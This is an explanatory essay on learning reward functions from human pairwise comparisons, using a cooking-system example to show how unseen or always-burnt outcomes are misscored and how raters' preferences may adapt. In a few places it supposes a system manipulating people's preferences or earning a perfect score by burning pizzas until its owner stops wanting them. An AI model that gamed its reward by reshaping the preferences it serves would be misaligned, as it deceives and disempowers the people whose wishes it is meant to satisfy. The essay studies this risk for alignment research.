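# Preference shift in reward learning when the human sees only a narrow set of episodes

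## Learning a reward from ranked episodes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number for how well it did, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that later numbers are higher. The rule that produces the number is the reward function, and traditionally a designer writes it by hand. This is easy for a game with a score but much harder for ordinary jobs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to write "a good scrambled egg" as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A formula that is only roughly right can still fail, because training pushes the system towards whatever the formula rewards, intended or not.

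People can usually tell which of two eggs they would rather eat, even if they could never write a formula for a good one. Preference-based reward learning relies on this ability. A person compares recorded runs of the system's behaviour, a fitting procedure turns the comparisons into a reward function, and the system trains on that function instead of a hand-written one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. The name now more widely used, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came later and also covers other kinds of feedback, such as corrections and written comments.

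An episode is one complete run of the system's behaviour (much of the literature calls it a "trajectory"), and a segment is part of an episode. The person compares episodes produced by the system under training, so if the system never does something the person would love, that behaviour will not appear in any comparison.

### The loop, with dinner as the episode

In August 2022 Felix Hofstätter published a short post on LessWrong, a forum with a good deal of discussion of AI safety, under the title *On Preference Manipulation in Reward Learning Processes*. His example is a cooking system for which one episode is one dinner. Suppose it can make pizza, lasagne or toast. Training then goes round like this:

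1. The system cooks a batch of dinners, following its current policy (the rule by which it chooses each action). At the very start the policy may be random.
2. A selection procedure picks pairs of dinners from the batch, and a person says which of each pair is better. The recorded answer is a label.
3. A learning algorithm fits a reward model to all the labels so far. The reward model is a function that scores any episode, including the great majority that no person will ever look at.
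4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its dinners score higher on the reward model.
5. The changed system cooks again, and the next pairs come from these new dinners.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel. Their raters compared clips of one or two seconds, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. Raters could also call the two clips equal or say that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the database. With about 700 comparisons, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons from human raters, and the results were less consistent. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, in less than an hour.

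The method's main appeal is that it needs little human feedback. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment and used the reward model in place of the human for the rest. Because the reward model has to cover so much from so little feedback, it matters a great deal which interactions the human sees.

### From answers to utilities

To get from "this one" to a number, the fitting step needs an assumption about how a person's answers depend on what the person wants. The assumption is the preference model, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For episodes A and B,

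P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when choosing between A and B. u(A) is the utility of A, a number for how much the person actually values it, and u(B) is the same for B. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the two utilities are equal, the exponential term is exp(0), which is 1, and the probability is one half. As u(A) increases relative to u(B), the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 1 without reaching it.

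Hofstätter gives no utilities for his dishes, so some have to come from outside his post. Let a well-made pizza be worth 3, lasagne 1 and toast 0. Then:

| Pair | Gap in utility | Probability of choosing the better dish |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza over lasagne | 2 | 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88 |
| Lasagne over toast | 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73 |
| Pizza over toast | 3 | 1 / (1 + 0.050) = 0.95 |

In this model, people choose somewhat unreliably. A person with these utilities who chooses between pizza and lasagne a hundred times will pick lasagne about twelve times, without any change in their preferences. A single label in favour of lasagne is therefore weak evidence about what they prefer. Christiano and colleagues thought the plain formula still understated human error, because it predicts almost no mistakes when the gap in utility is large, while real raters continue to make some. They assumed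 a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which would lower the 0.88 to 0.84. The plain formula is good enough for the cooking example.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to find the utilities that make the observed labels most probable. With only two dishes, the algorithm can calculate the gap directly as the natural logarithm of P/(1−P). If the person chose lasagne over toast in 73 pairs out of 100, the estimated gap is ln(73/27), or 0.99, close to the true value of 1. The reward model is usually a neural network that scores an episode step by step and adds up the scores, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that these sums make the observed labels more probable.

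Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labels of this kind reveal only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the rewards of all three dishes leaves every probability in the table unchanged. Setting toast at 0 is therefore arbitrary, but the difference of 2 between pizza and lasagne is a claim about how this person would choose.

A chain of comparisons must also link two items before the labels can determine the gap between their rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, states that in the Bradley–Terry model the data support meaningful comparisons only between items that similar comparisons connect. If every pair so far has been lasagne against toast, the labels fit equally well whether pizza's reward is 3 or −5.

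### What the person gets to see

Even a good selection procedure in step 2 does not solve this problem, because it can pick the most informative episodes the agent has produced but cannot add kinds of episode the agent has never produced. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors on different samples of the labels, drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent the rater the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. Every candidate still came from the agent's own behaviour.

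This arrangement is typical. In the generic algorithm Kaufmann and colleagues describe, a store of episodes starts with random ones, the current policy keeps adding more, and the questions for the human are drawn from the store. They report that most earlier work used such stored episodes directly. At the time, they considered generating episodes specifically to ask a person about them an interesting research direction.

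The person may never see a decent pizza. Suppose the starting policy produces one in a thousand dinners, and the person judges 700 pairs, or 1,400 dinners. If each dinner is an independent draw, the chance that none of them is a decent pizza is 0.999 to the power 1,400, about 25%. At one pizza in ten thousand dinners, it is about 87%. These figures assume the policy stays fixed. Once the labels rank lasagne above toast, training makes lasagne more common, and pizza may well become rarer than it was at the start, which would make the person even less likely to see one.

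The case is slightly different when the system does make pizza but makes it badly. Making a good pizza takes practice, and the system practises what the reward model scores highly. Its early pizzas are burnt, and the person prefers toast. The reward model learns to score the burnt-pizza episodes low, training steers the policy away from them, and the system never gets the practice that would have made its pizzas good. This happens even though every label is accurate about the two dinners compared. The schedule of questions can make the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues asked most often at the beginning of training so that the reward model would be usable early, but a system does everything badly at that stage.

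Language models go through the same loop, with answers in place of dinners. Liu and colleagues describe how people compare answers that the model has generated to the same prompt, and the language model then trains on a reward model fitted to those comparisons. As with the pizza, people can't compare an answer that the model never writes.

The loop does not have to narrow. Fresh comparisons from the changed system can bring in better behaviour that the old system could not produce, and Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they gathered all their comparisons at the start. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theoretical reason. They study a simplified setting in which an algorithm updates the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Coverage is how far the episodes in the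 data include the behaviour that a good policy would produce. If each batch of new comparisons is large enough, every update improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative than the last.

How large a batch is "large enough" in that result depends on the starting coverage, and worse coverage requires a larger batch. Kim and colleagues cite earlier worst-case results in which the starting policy is so lopsided that it is unlikely to try the best action even once. In those cases, even a learner that keeps collecting new comparisons may need an exponentially large number of them. A cooking system that makes one pizza in ten thousand dinners is much closer to the worst case than to the favorable one. The theory also assumes that the person's utilities are fixed, so it can't be used to predict whether the person changes along the way.

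### Growing content with lasagne

Hofstätter was interested in that last possibility. In his example, the person starts out strongly preferring pizza to lasagne. The system either never shows an episode with pizza or fails whenever it tries to bake a pizza. He suggests that the person may eventually be content with lasagne.

In the numbers above, the system settles on a dish worth 1 when it could have made one worth 3. The shortfall, the utility of the best achievable outcome minus that of the outcome the system settles on, is 3 − 1 = 2. Training has achieved a third of the possible improvement over toast. Yet the labels look normal, because the person prefers lasagne to toast about as often as the formula predicts. The reward model is also right about both dishes, and the system reliably makes the better one.

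The shortfall is measured against the best achievable outcome, so it is 2 only if the system could have learned to make a good pizza. If the oven cannot get hot enough for pizza and nobody is going to buy another, lasagne is the best achievable outcome, the shortfall is zero, and the person is right to be content.

In Hofstätter's view, watching and ranking episodes presumably leaves the person's preference largely unchanged, and the person would still take the pizza if it were on offer. He worried more about assistance games, in which the person and the system cook together and the system can sway the person with questions and remarks. He sketched a remedy, a penalty on predicted shifts in preference, but offered it for reward learning in general. The system has far fewer ways to influence the person when the person only ranks finished dinners. This is a sensible argument that ranking is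 less risky, but a weak one that ranking has no effect, which he presented only as an assumption.

An example elsewhere in his post gives some reason to question the assumption. A person doubts an exotic recipe, sees the system cook it, and ends up loving the dish. He counts this as a harmless change, and it surely is. But if one good episode can move a dish up in someone's ordering, it is not obvious why twenty burnt pizzas could not move one down. A defender can reply that the demonstration may have corrected a mistaken belief about how the recipe would turn out without changing the person's tastes. The same reply would then have to apply to the person who has watched twenty pizzas burn, and who may now expect this system to make bad pizza while liking pizza as much as ever.

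Hofstätter's September 2022 follow-up, *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs*, presents a model in which the reward the human intends can change with the system's actions and the state of the world. He means the model to cover both RLHF and assistance games. He doubts that people could still give useful feedback if what the system shows them had no causal effect on their beliefs. He assumes that human beliefs are "stable", meaning that data is safe to look at if it wasn't produced to manipulate, but he calls this an oversimplification. He says he has run no experiments.

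The claim about ranking is therefore a conjecture, but the utilities make it testable. After a long run of lasagne, an experimenter could repeatedly offer the person a choice between a well-made pizza and a well-made lasagne to estimate the probability that they choose pizza. They should choose it about 88 times in 100 if their preference hasn't changed, about 50 times if the gap in utility has closed, and fewer than 50 if the ordering has reversed. We can't tell these cases apart from the labels already in the database, because no label compares a well-made pizza with anything.

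## Telling a changed preference from a missing option

At least four things could lead a person to settle for lasagne. In each case below, the person initially values a well-made pizza at 3, lasagne at 1 and toast at 0.

1. Pizza was missing. The person only ever chose between lasagne and toast, and lasagne is the better of the two.
2. The person doubts the system. They like pizza as much as ever, but they have watched so many burn that they expect the next one to burn as well.
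3. The person's standard has dropped. A standard is the level of performance against which someone calls an episode good or bad. Lasagne used to fall short of it and now passes.
4. The person's taste has changed. Pizza itself is worth less to them now, say 0.5 instead of 3.

Only a changed taste is a preference shift, meaning a change in how the person would rank the dishes if all of them were on offer. If pizza was missing or the person doubts the system, the designer should have the system make a good pizza and show it to them. It is much less clear that the person would want it if their taste has changed.

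*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems that influence the preferences they serve, makes this point more generally. If we judge a system only by how well it satisfies people's stated preferences, we cannot tell whether it respects their agency or gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

### When a good pizza turns up

A probe pair is a comparison that includes the outcome left out so far, such as a choice between a well-made pizza and a well-made lasagne. If pizza was only missing from the earlier options, the person chooses it 88% of the time. If its value to them has fallen to 0.5, which is 0.5 below lasagne's, they choose it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or 38%.

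A person who doubts the system will answer differently depending on what the experimenter offers. A finished pizza that is plainly not burnt leaves nothing to doubt, and they choose it over lasagne 88% of the time. If the offer is only a promise that the system will cook a pizza tonight, they have to allow for another burnt one. A burnt pizza might be worth −1 to someone who would rather have toast. If they think the system succeeds with probability q, the promise is worth 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 on average. Someone who expects one success in ten attempts values the promise at −0.6 and picks it over lasagne only 17% of the time. This is even lower than a real change of taste would produce, so a probe pair should consist of finished dinners.

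A lowered standard is harder to identify. A person who now calls lasagne good, but still compares dinners by how much they value each, chooses pizza over lasagne 88% of the time. A person who only sorts dinners into "good enough" (worth 1) and "not good enough" (worth 0) still chooses lasagne over toast 73% of the time, but chooses between pizza and lasagne at random because both are good enough. An experimenter could easily mistake this for a fall in pizza's utility to 1. One check is to offer a superb lasagne and an ordinary one. Someone who only sorts dinners would be indifferent, while someone who merely likes pizza less would still pick the superb lasagne.

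| Why the person accepts lasagne | Lasagne over toast | Finished pizza over lasagne | Promise of pizza over lasagne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza was missing | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| They doubt the system | 73% | 88% | 17% |
| Their standard dropped | 73% | 88%, or 50% if they only sort | 88%, or 50% if they only sort |
| They like pizza less | 73% | 38% | 38% |

(The last column assumes that everyone except the doubter trusts the system to deliver.)

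The experimenter should test pizza against lasagne as well as toast. A person whose taste has changed would still choose pizza over toast 62% of the time, down from 95%. Anyone who looked only at which dish the person chose more often would miss the change.

### Why more of the same labels don't help

The second column of the table is the same all the way down, and collecting more labels of that kind will not change this. Suppose the person has compared lasagne with toast n times and chosen lasagne k times. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of any particular sequence of such labels is

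p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p is the probability of choosing lasagne over toast, which depends only on the utilities of those two dishes. Two people, one with utilities of 3, 1 and 0 and the other with utilities of 0.5, 1 and 0, are equally likely to produce any given set of labels. An analyst who thought the two equally likely at the start should still think so after a million labels.

Ten labels on the probe pair would give much stronger evidence. A person with the old tastes is about 2.3 times as likely to choose pizza as a person with the new ones (0.88 against 0.38), who is about 5.2 times as likely to choose lasagne (0.62 against 0.12). If the person picks pizza nine times out of ten, an analyst who started at even odds can move to roughly 390 to 1 that the taste has not changed. This assumes that the ten answers are independent and that these two people are the only candidates.

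### Which changes a comparison registers

Even with pizza on the table, a comparison registers only some of the ways in which a person's utilities can change.

Adding a constant c to every utility doesn't change the difference between any two of them, since (u(A) + c) − (u(B) + c) = u(A) − u(B). So a person who has lost interest in food generally, and now values the three dishes at 1, −1 and −2, gives the same labels as before.

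A change of standard disappears in the same way. Suppose the person has a standard s and calls a dinner good with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − s))). If s drops from 2 to 0.5, the share of the time they call lasagne good rises from 27% to 62%. In a comparison, s is subtracted from u for both dinners and cancels, so lasagne still beats toast 73% of the time. The drop will therefore never show up in comparisons, and researchers who collect only ratings might mistake it for a growing love of lasagne.

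Multiplying every utility by a positive number k changes the gap between pizza and lasagne to 2k. With k at 0.5, the person chooses pizza 73% of the time instead of 88%, and with k at 2 they choose it 98% of the time. Pizza remains the more likely choice for every k, so rescaling changes only how noisy the answers are.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a more general rule that makes the noise explicit. A choice set is the set of options a person is in fact choosing among. In their rule, the probability of picking option c from choice set C is

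P(c given C) = exp(β × u(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × u(c′)) over every option c′ in C)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero they pick at random, and as β grows they make fewer mistakes. With only two options, dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × u(c)) gives the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap multiplied by β. The scale k and the reliability β enter only as a product, so nobody can tell from the labels whether a person cares less about dinner or is answering more carelessly.

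If the person chooses pizza over lasagne, the probe pair, only 73% of the time, pizza may have fallen from 3 to 2, or the person may be tired and clicking at random more often. An anchor pair, a comparison repeated over time to detect change, can help distinguish the two explanations. With lasagne against toast as the anchor, the person still chooses lasagne 73% of the time if only pizza has lost value, but 62% of the time if carelessness has halved every effective gap in value.

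A change in what the person cares about can even reverse the order of the dishes. Suppose a dish's utility is its taste minus w times its greasiness, where w is how much the person minds grease. Pizza has 4 for taste and 1 for grease, lasagne has 1 for taste and 0 for grease, and toast has 0 for both. With w at 1, the utilities are 3, 1 and 0, as before. If the person starts to mind grease more, pizza falls below lasagne once w passes 3. At 3.5, pizza's utility is 0.5, while lasagne and toast are still at 1 and 0.

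The labels comparing lasagne with toast don't show this change because neither dish is greasy. If lasagne had scored 1.5 for taste and 0.5 for grease, it would still have been worth 1 at the start, but with w at 3.5 it would be worth −0.25, and the person would choose toast over it 56% of the time. An analyst can therefore sometimes detect a change of taste from a narrow set of episodes, if the dishes in it share the relevant feature with the missing dish. To infer anything about pizza, the analyst also has to know which features matter to the person and how greasy the pizza would have been.

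Other causes of preference change would also affect the lasagne-and-toast labels. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a formal treatment of such changes, draws on a list of causes from economics that includes habit formation and satiation. If the raters ate the dinners, habit would presumably raise the share of labels favouring lasagne over toast, and satiation after weeks of lasagne would lower it.

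### Getting the choice set wrong

We cannot interpret a choice correctly without knowing what the person was choosing among. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has two packs, but the shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot programmed to assume that the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues call this error choice set misspecification.

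An analyst would make the same mistake about dinner by assuming that pizza had always been available. If all three dishes were available and β were 1, a person with utilities of 3 for pizza, 1 for lasagne and 0 for toast would pick pizza 84% of the time, lasagne 11% and toast 4%. But the analyst's data contain a hundred choices, with 73 for lasagne, 27 for toast and none for pizza. For a hundred choices without pizza to be even 5% likely, pizza's utility would have to be about −2.2, far below toast's. The analyst would conclude that the person can't stand pizza, although it is their favourite dish and was never served.

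Freedman and colleagues label each of these errors with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option was open to the human, and B if it was only in the choice set the robot's model assumes. The number describes how the assumed set relates to the real one. There is no class B1, because 1 means the assumed set lies wholly inside the human's, so it cannot contain an option the human lacks.

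| Class | Best option | Assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Open to the human | Smaller: lies inside the real one | 0.04 |
| A2 | Open to the human | Larger: contains the real one | −0.04 |
| A3 | Open to the human | Overlaps the real one | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only in the assumed set | Larger: contains the real one | 0.228 |
| B3 | Only in the assumed set | Overlaps the real one | 2.059 |

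The regret figures come from simulations. A robot starts in one corner of a 20 by 20 grid, where some squares contain lava. Reaching the goal in the opposite corner earns a reward of 2, and every step carries the same penalty. A simulated human demonstrates the best route in their own choice set. Freedman and colleagues then inferred the reward twice, once with the human's real choice set and once with the wrong one. Regret is how much true reward the robot loses by acting on the second inference instead of the first. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption about the choice set sometimes brings the inferred reward closer to the true one.

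Freedman and colleagues ran 24 trials per class. The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set often made no difference to the robot's performance. The results for classes A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, and the researchers prove why. If the human would give the same feedback from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns every loss into an equal gain. The mean for B3 is high because of a few trials with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In that class, the human's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the human wants.

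The pizza error belongs to class B2 because the analyst's assumed set contains all the person's real options plus a better dish. An experiment by Freedman and colleagues, in a fifth grid, appears to be of the same kind. The simulated human considers only routes that end at the goal, as people naturally might, because "goal" suggests the end of a journey. The robot's model treats the goal as one feature among several and includes a route that stops elsewhere and avoids the lava. The human never considers that route and demonstrates a long one through lava. Inferring the reward as if the human had considered and rejected the lava-free route produced a regret of 0.666.

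Overlooking one route did a lot of damage, but this was a single grid built to illustrate the problem, with a simulated human. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that their other choice sets, which they drew at random, are not realistic either. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of error can be serious, but we cannot use them to estimate how often it happens with real people.

Pairwise comparison largely avoids the problem. As Freedman and colleagues explain, the choice set for a comparison is simply the two episodes the person is comparing. The software put both on the screen, so nobody has to guess. With a demonstration, the person could have done countless other things, and the designer has to guess which of them the person considered. (A rater can still fail to look at one of the two clips, much like the shopper with the peanuts.)

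The error can also recur when someone interprets the results. If lasagne won most of its comparisons with toast, we have learned only that the person usually prefers lasagne to toast. A designer who concludes that lasagne is the dinner this person wants most, and stops training there, has mistaken the better of two dishes for the best of everything the system could have cooked.

Two suggestions in the paper do not help much here. The first is that a robot should fall back on safe behaviour when the human chooses something outside the assumed set, since the assumption must then be wrong. Lasagne is in both sets, so choosing it would never trigger the fallback. The second, which Freedman and colleagues offer tentatively, is to err towards assuming a large choice set, because class A2 tends to be harmless and B3 is so harmful. That is reasonable when the real choice set is unknown, but with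 pairwise comparisons it is known, and enlarging the assumed set to include pizza would introduce the error the designer wants to avoid.

### Sour grapes or good enough

It is not obvious why someone would like a dish less because nobody serves it. One explanation goes back to the fable of the fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and declares them sour. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. According to Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), people unconsciously change what they want because they believe an option is unavailable. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the change, on Elster's account, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something one can't have.

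Elster was concerned with utilitarianism, the view that the right outcome best satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never get any.

The shortfall has the same problem. When the system serves lasagne, the shortfall is still 2 by the person's old utilities. But if the utility of pizza has fallen to 0.5, lasagne is now the best achievable dinner, and the shortfall by the new utilities is zero. A system could therefore get a perfect score by burning pizzas until its owner stopped wanting them.

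A preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* argues that if preferences adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever we did, so the instruction to satisfy them would not guide action. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the problem of adapted preferences for AI systems that learn from people's behaviour. People may want less because they have adapted to their situation and wrongly believe that it is all they are entitled to hope for.

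Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, in which a person knows their options are limited and deliberately adjusts their wants to fit. According to Colburn, Elster observes that sour grapes usually involves downgrading what is out of reach, while character planning involves upgrading what is available. Downgrading pizza's utility from 3 to 0.5 leaves lasagne's share against toast at 73%. Upgrading lasagne's utility from 1 to 3.5 instead also puts pizza 0.5 behind lasagne, giving the same 38% on the probe pair, but it raises lasagne's share against toast to 97%. Ordinary labels would therefore pick up the deliberate change but miss the unconscious one.

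Elster also notes that sour grapes tends to overshoot. To be at peace with lasagne, a person only needs their value for pizza to fall to 1, but it may fall to 0.5. Colburn treats both contrasts as descriptions of what usually happens. He distinguishes the two processes by awareness instead, arguing that people whose preferences have adapted are necessarily unaware of the explanation for the change. If he is right, an experimenter learns little by asking raters whether the lack of pizza has changed their taste, and has to offer them pizza and see what they choose.

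*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published by the economist Herbert Simon in 1955, describes how people settle for less without any change in what they want. In his example, a house seller starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in, until one of them meets it. More generally, people look at options one after another and take the first that reaches their "aspiration level", which falls when satisfactory options are hard to find. Economists now call this satisficing.

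Simon anticipates the objection that any rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices were very satisfactory. One of his replies is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. When several arrive together, the seller considers the highest. On this view, a person who accepts lasagne has not come to prefer it to pizza, any more than a seller who accepts $16,000 has come to prefer it to $25,000.

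In Simon's account, people can also respond to poor options by looking for others. He reports that when he gave students and friends a decision problem, they were extremely reluctant to stick to the options it allowed and kept trying to invent better ones. A rater with only two clips and two buttons cannot do this. If Simon's account applies to raters, we should expect them to adjust mostly by changing their standards.

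Satisficing supports Hofstätter's presumption that the person would still take the pizza if it were offered. Adaptive preferences count against it, because the fox might turn down the grapes even if someone handed them to him. Neither account settles the matter, because Simon and Elster weren't studying people who rank episodes, and Simon says he relies on common experience and "casual empiricism".

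Sour grapes may not involve a change of taste. The fox says something false about the grapes, but he may like sweet grapes as much as he ever did. Some economists would want to explain every such case without a change of taste. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* examines the claim that we can explain behaviour in general by assuming that people's tastes are fixed. In the simplest of its three models, all changes in preference come from new information. Hill (2007), in *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, also compares three models of the fable, and finds that existing theories of preference change do not give a clear understanding of it. For the cooking system, the question is at least partly testable. A fox with a mistaken belief should change his mind once he has tasted a sweet grape, and a person who merely doubted the system should go back to choosing pizza 88% of the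 time.

Trying a food can also change how much a person likes it. Simon remarks that nobody knows how well they like cheese until they have eaten some. If a person chooses pizza 38% of the time at first and 88% of the time after eating a few good ones, they may have dropped a false belief, or they may have regained a taste for it. The experimenter should record the earliest answers separately, because they are the best evidence of what the person wanted before the test began.

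Elster's mechanism also distinguishes two situations that Hofstätter treats together: the system never shows pizza, or it always fails at making one. The fox knows about the grapes and is convinced that he can't have them. A rater who has never seen the system attempt a pizza may not have thought about pizza, and can always order one elsewhere, so that rater has little reason to feel frustrated and therefore to adapt. A rater who wants pizza and has watched the system burn twenty of them is much more like the fox, and Hofstätter's presumption is weaker in that case.

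## Fitting a reward when some outcomes were never shown

Even if the person's tastes never change (pizza stays at 3, lasagne at 1 and toast at 0) and every label is honest, the system can still end up cooking lasagne for good. The reward model scores every dinner, but no label describes a well-made pizza, so its score has to come from something other than the person's answers. The result depends on whether pizza was absent from the episodes or shown burnt.

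### No labels on pizza at all

As we saw, comparisons of lasagne with toast determine only the gap between their scores, which is about 1. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the labels given the scores, is the same whatever score pizza has.

To get a single answer, designers usually add a weak penalty on large values, such as a small multiple of the sum of the squared scores. Christiano and colleagues used a penalty of this type on the weights of their networks. If lasagne must score 1 more than toast, the sum of squares is smallest when lasagne scores 0.5, pizza 0 and toast −0.5. A system that maximises this reward cooks lasagne, although the right score for pizza on the same scale would be 2.5.

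More labels on lasagne and toast would leave pizza at 0, and so would adding other dishes to the comparisons. The labels depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every compared dish's score fits them equally well. The penalty is smallest when those scores average zero, and an unseen dish also gets zero. As long as each dish has its own score, the unseen dish therefore gets the average score of the compared dishes, and the best of those will score higher no matter how good the unseen dish really is.

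The average is a reasonable guess for a dish nobody has tried, but it becomes a problem when training maximises it as if it were a measurement. If a designer instead penalised the fitted rewards for their distance from a set of starting guesses, and set pizza's starting guess to 2, the same labels would produce a system that tries to cook pizza.

Real reward models score features that episodes share instead of keeping a separate score for each episode, so labels on some episodes can carry information about others. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, tested this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numbers, and a true reward that was a weighted sum of those numbers. They generated 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of the responses, leaving out the best one. They trained one policy on a fitted reward model and another with direct preference optimization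 (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the labels without fitting a separate reward model. Both methods made the unseen best response more likely.

This set-up favoured the methods because the true reward had exactly the form they assumed and the 50 labelled responses varied in all 16 dimensions. When Song and colleagues removed the shared features and treated 500 responses as unrelated, DPO still moved probability towards the unlabelled responses, but now did so whether or not they were good.

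### Pizza that always burns

Features can also mislead. Let a burnt pizza be worth −1, and fix toast at 0. The reward model describes a dinner by whether it is pizza and whether it is burnt, and adds up a weight for each:

r(dinner) = a × (1 if pizza) + b × (1 if burnt)

(Lasagne has its own weight, estimated from the labels as 1.) The true weights are a = 3 and b = −4, since a good pizza is worth 3 and burning it takes off 4. But in the data every pizza is burnt and nothing else is. The person picks toast over burnt pizza 73% of the time, so the fitting procedure can determine that a + b = −1, but not the value of either weight.

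An equal penalty on the squares of both weights gives a = −0.5 and b = −0.5. These squares sum to 0.5, while those of the true weights sum to 25, so even a weak penalty strongly favours the wrong answer. The model then scores a good pizza, which has the pizza feature but not the burnt one, at −0.5.

To compare the two fits, we can add 0.5 to every score in the never-shown case, which puts toast at 0 there too:

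| Dinner | Utility | Score if pizza was never shown | Score if pizza always burnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pizza | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lasagne | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt pizza | −1 | no labels | −1 |

(If we had fixed toast at 0 before fitting the never-shown case, pizza would have come out level with toast. It does worse when it always burns under either convention.)

The system cooks lasagne in both cases, but seeing only burnt pizzas gives it a worse estimate of pizza's value than seeing none. With no pizza in the data, pizza's score is a neutral guess. With twenty burnt pizzas, the fit attributes half the penalty for burning to pizza itself, so the model ranks a perfect pizza below toast. Training on this reward also gives the system no incentive to practise making pizza. A half-burnt pizza is really worth 3 − 2 = 1, as much as lasagne, but the fitted weights score it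 at −0.75. The score rises as the burning decreases, but it never reaches toast's.

The gap in the data is also harder to notice when the system always burns pizza. A designer who counts labels by dish would see at once if pizza had none, but in this case would find hundreds of comparisons that include pizza, all accurate.

Showing one burnt lasagne could help more here than showing a thousand burnt pizzas. If burning also lowers the value of lasagne by 4, a burnt lasagne is worth −3. Enough comparisons between it and toast would then give b = −4, and therefore a = −1 − b = 3. The model would score a good pizza correctly even though nobody had ever seen one.

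*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning from partly corrupted labels, states the general condition that the data must cover *differences* in features, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. When burnt pizza is compared with toast, "pizza" and "burnt" vary together. Nothing in the data varies one without the other, so the data can't separate their effects, which is necessary to score a good pizza.

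Even if every kind of dinner appears at least once, the labels may be too lopsided to be useful. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that even when a policy gives every option some chance, the guarantees can be weak if some differences rarely occur. For example, if the data contains one unburnt pizza and a thousand burnt ones, only one noisy label separates the two weights.

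The same paper warns that when the true reward doesn't have the form the model assumes, more labels may not remove the resulting error. Suppose burning lowers the value of lasagne by only 2, because people don't mind a dark crust on it. Burnt lasagne is then worth −1, and the fit gives b = −2 and a = 1, so a good pizza gets a value of 1, the same as lasagne. This is an improvement on −0.5, but more labels on these dinners will never raise the pizza's value to 3.

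### Measuring coverage

To put a number on coverage, let π(y) be the share of dinners of type y that a policy π would cook, and μ(y) their share in the labelled data. The data cover π with constant C if

π(y) / μ(y) ≤ C for every y

where 0/0 counts as 0. If half the labelled dinners are lasagne, a policy that always cooks lasagne has a C of 2. For a policy that always cooks good pizza, C is 1,000 if one labelled dinner in a thousand is a good pizza, and infinite if none is.

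C matters because it limits how large the error on a rare outcome can be when the average error is small. Suppose the reward model's squared error, averaged over the data, is only 0.01. If pizza makes up a thousandth of the data, all of that error could come from pizza, where the squared error would be 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The model's reward for pizza could then be wrong by √10, or about 3.2, which is enough to rank pizza below toast.

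The least demanding condition in common use, called single-policy coverage or concentrability, requires the data to cover only the best policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), when the concentrability coefficient C is finite, the number of samples that suffices for a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to C. When C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that improvement is then impossible "without further assumptions". One such assumption is that burning lowers every dish's reward by the same amount.

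These results describe the worst case in general reinforcement learning on fixed data, where the learner sees rewards directly. In the cooking example, the learner does better than its data, because always cooking lasagne is worth 1 and an even mix of lasagne and toast is worth 0.5 on average. But no algorithm can establish from those labels that pizza would be worth 3.

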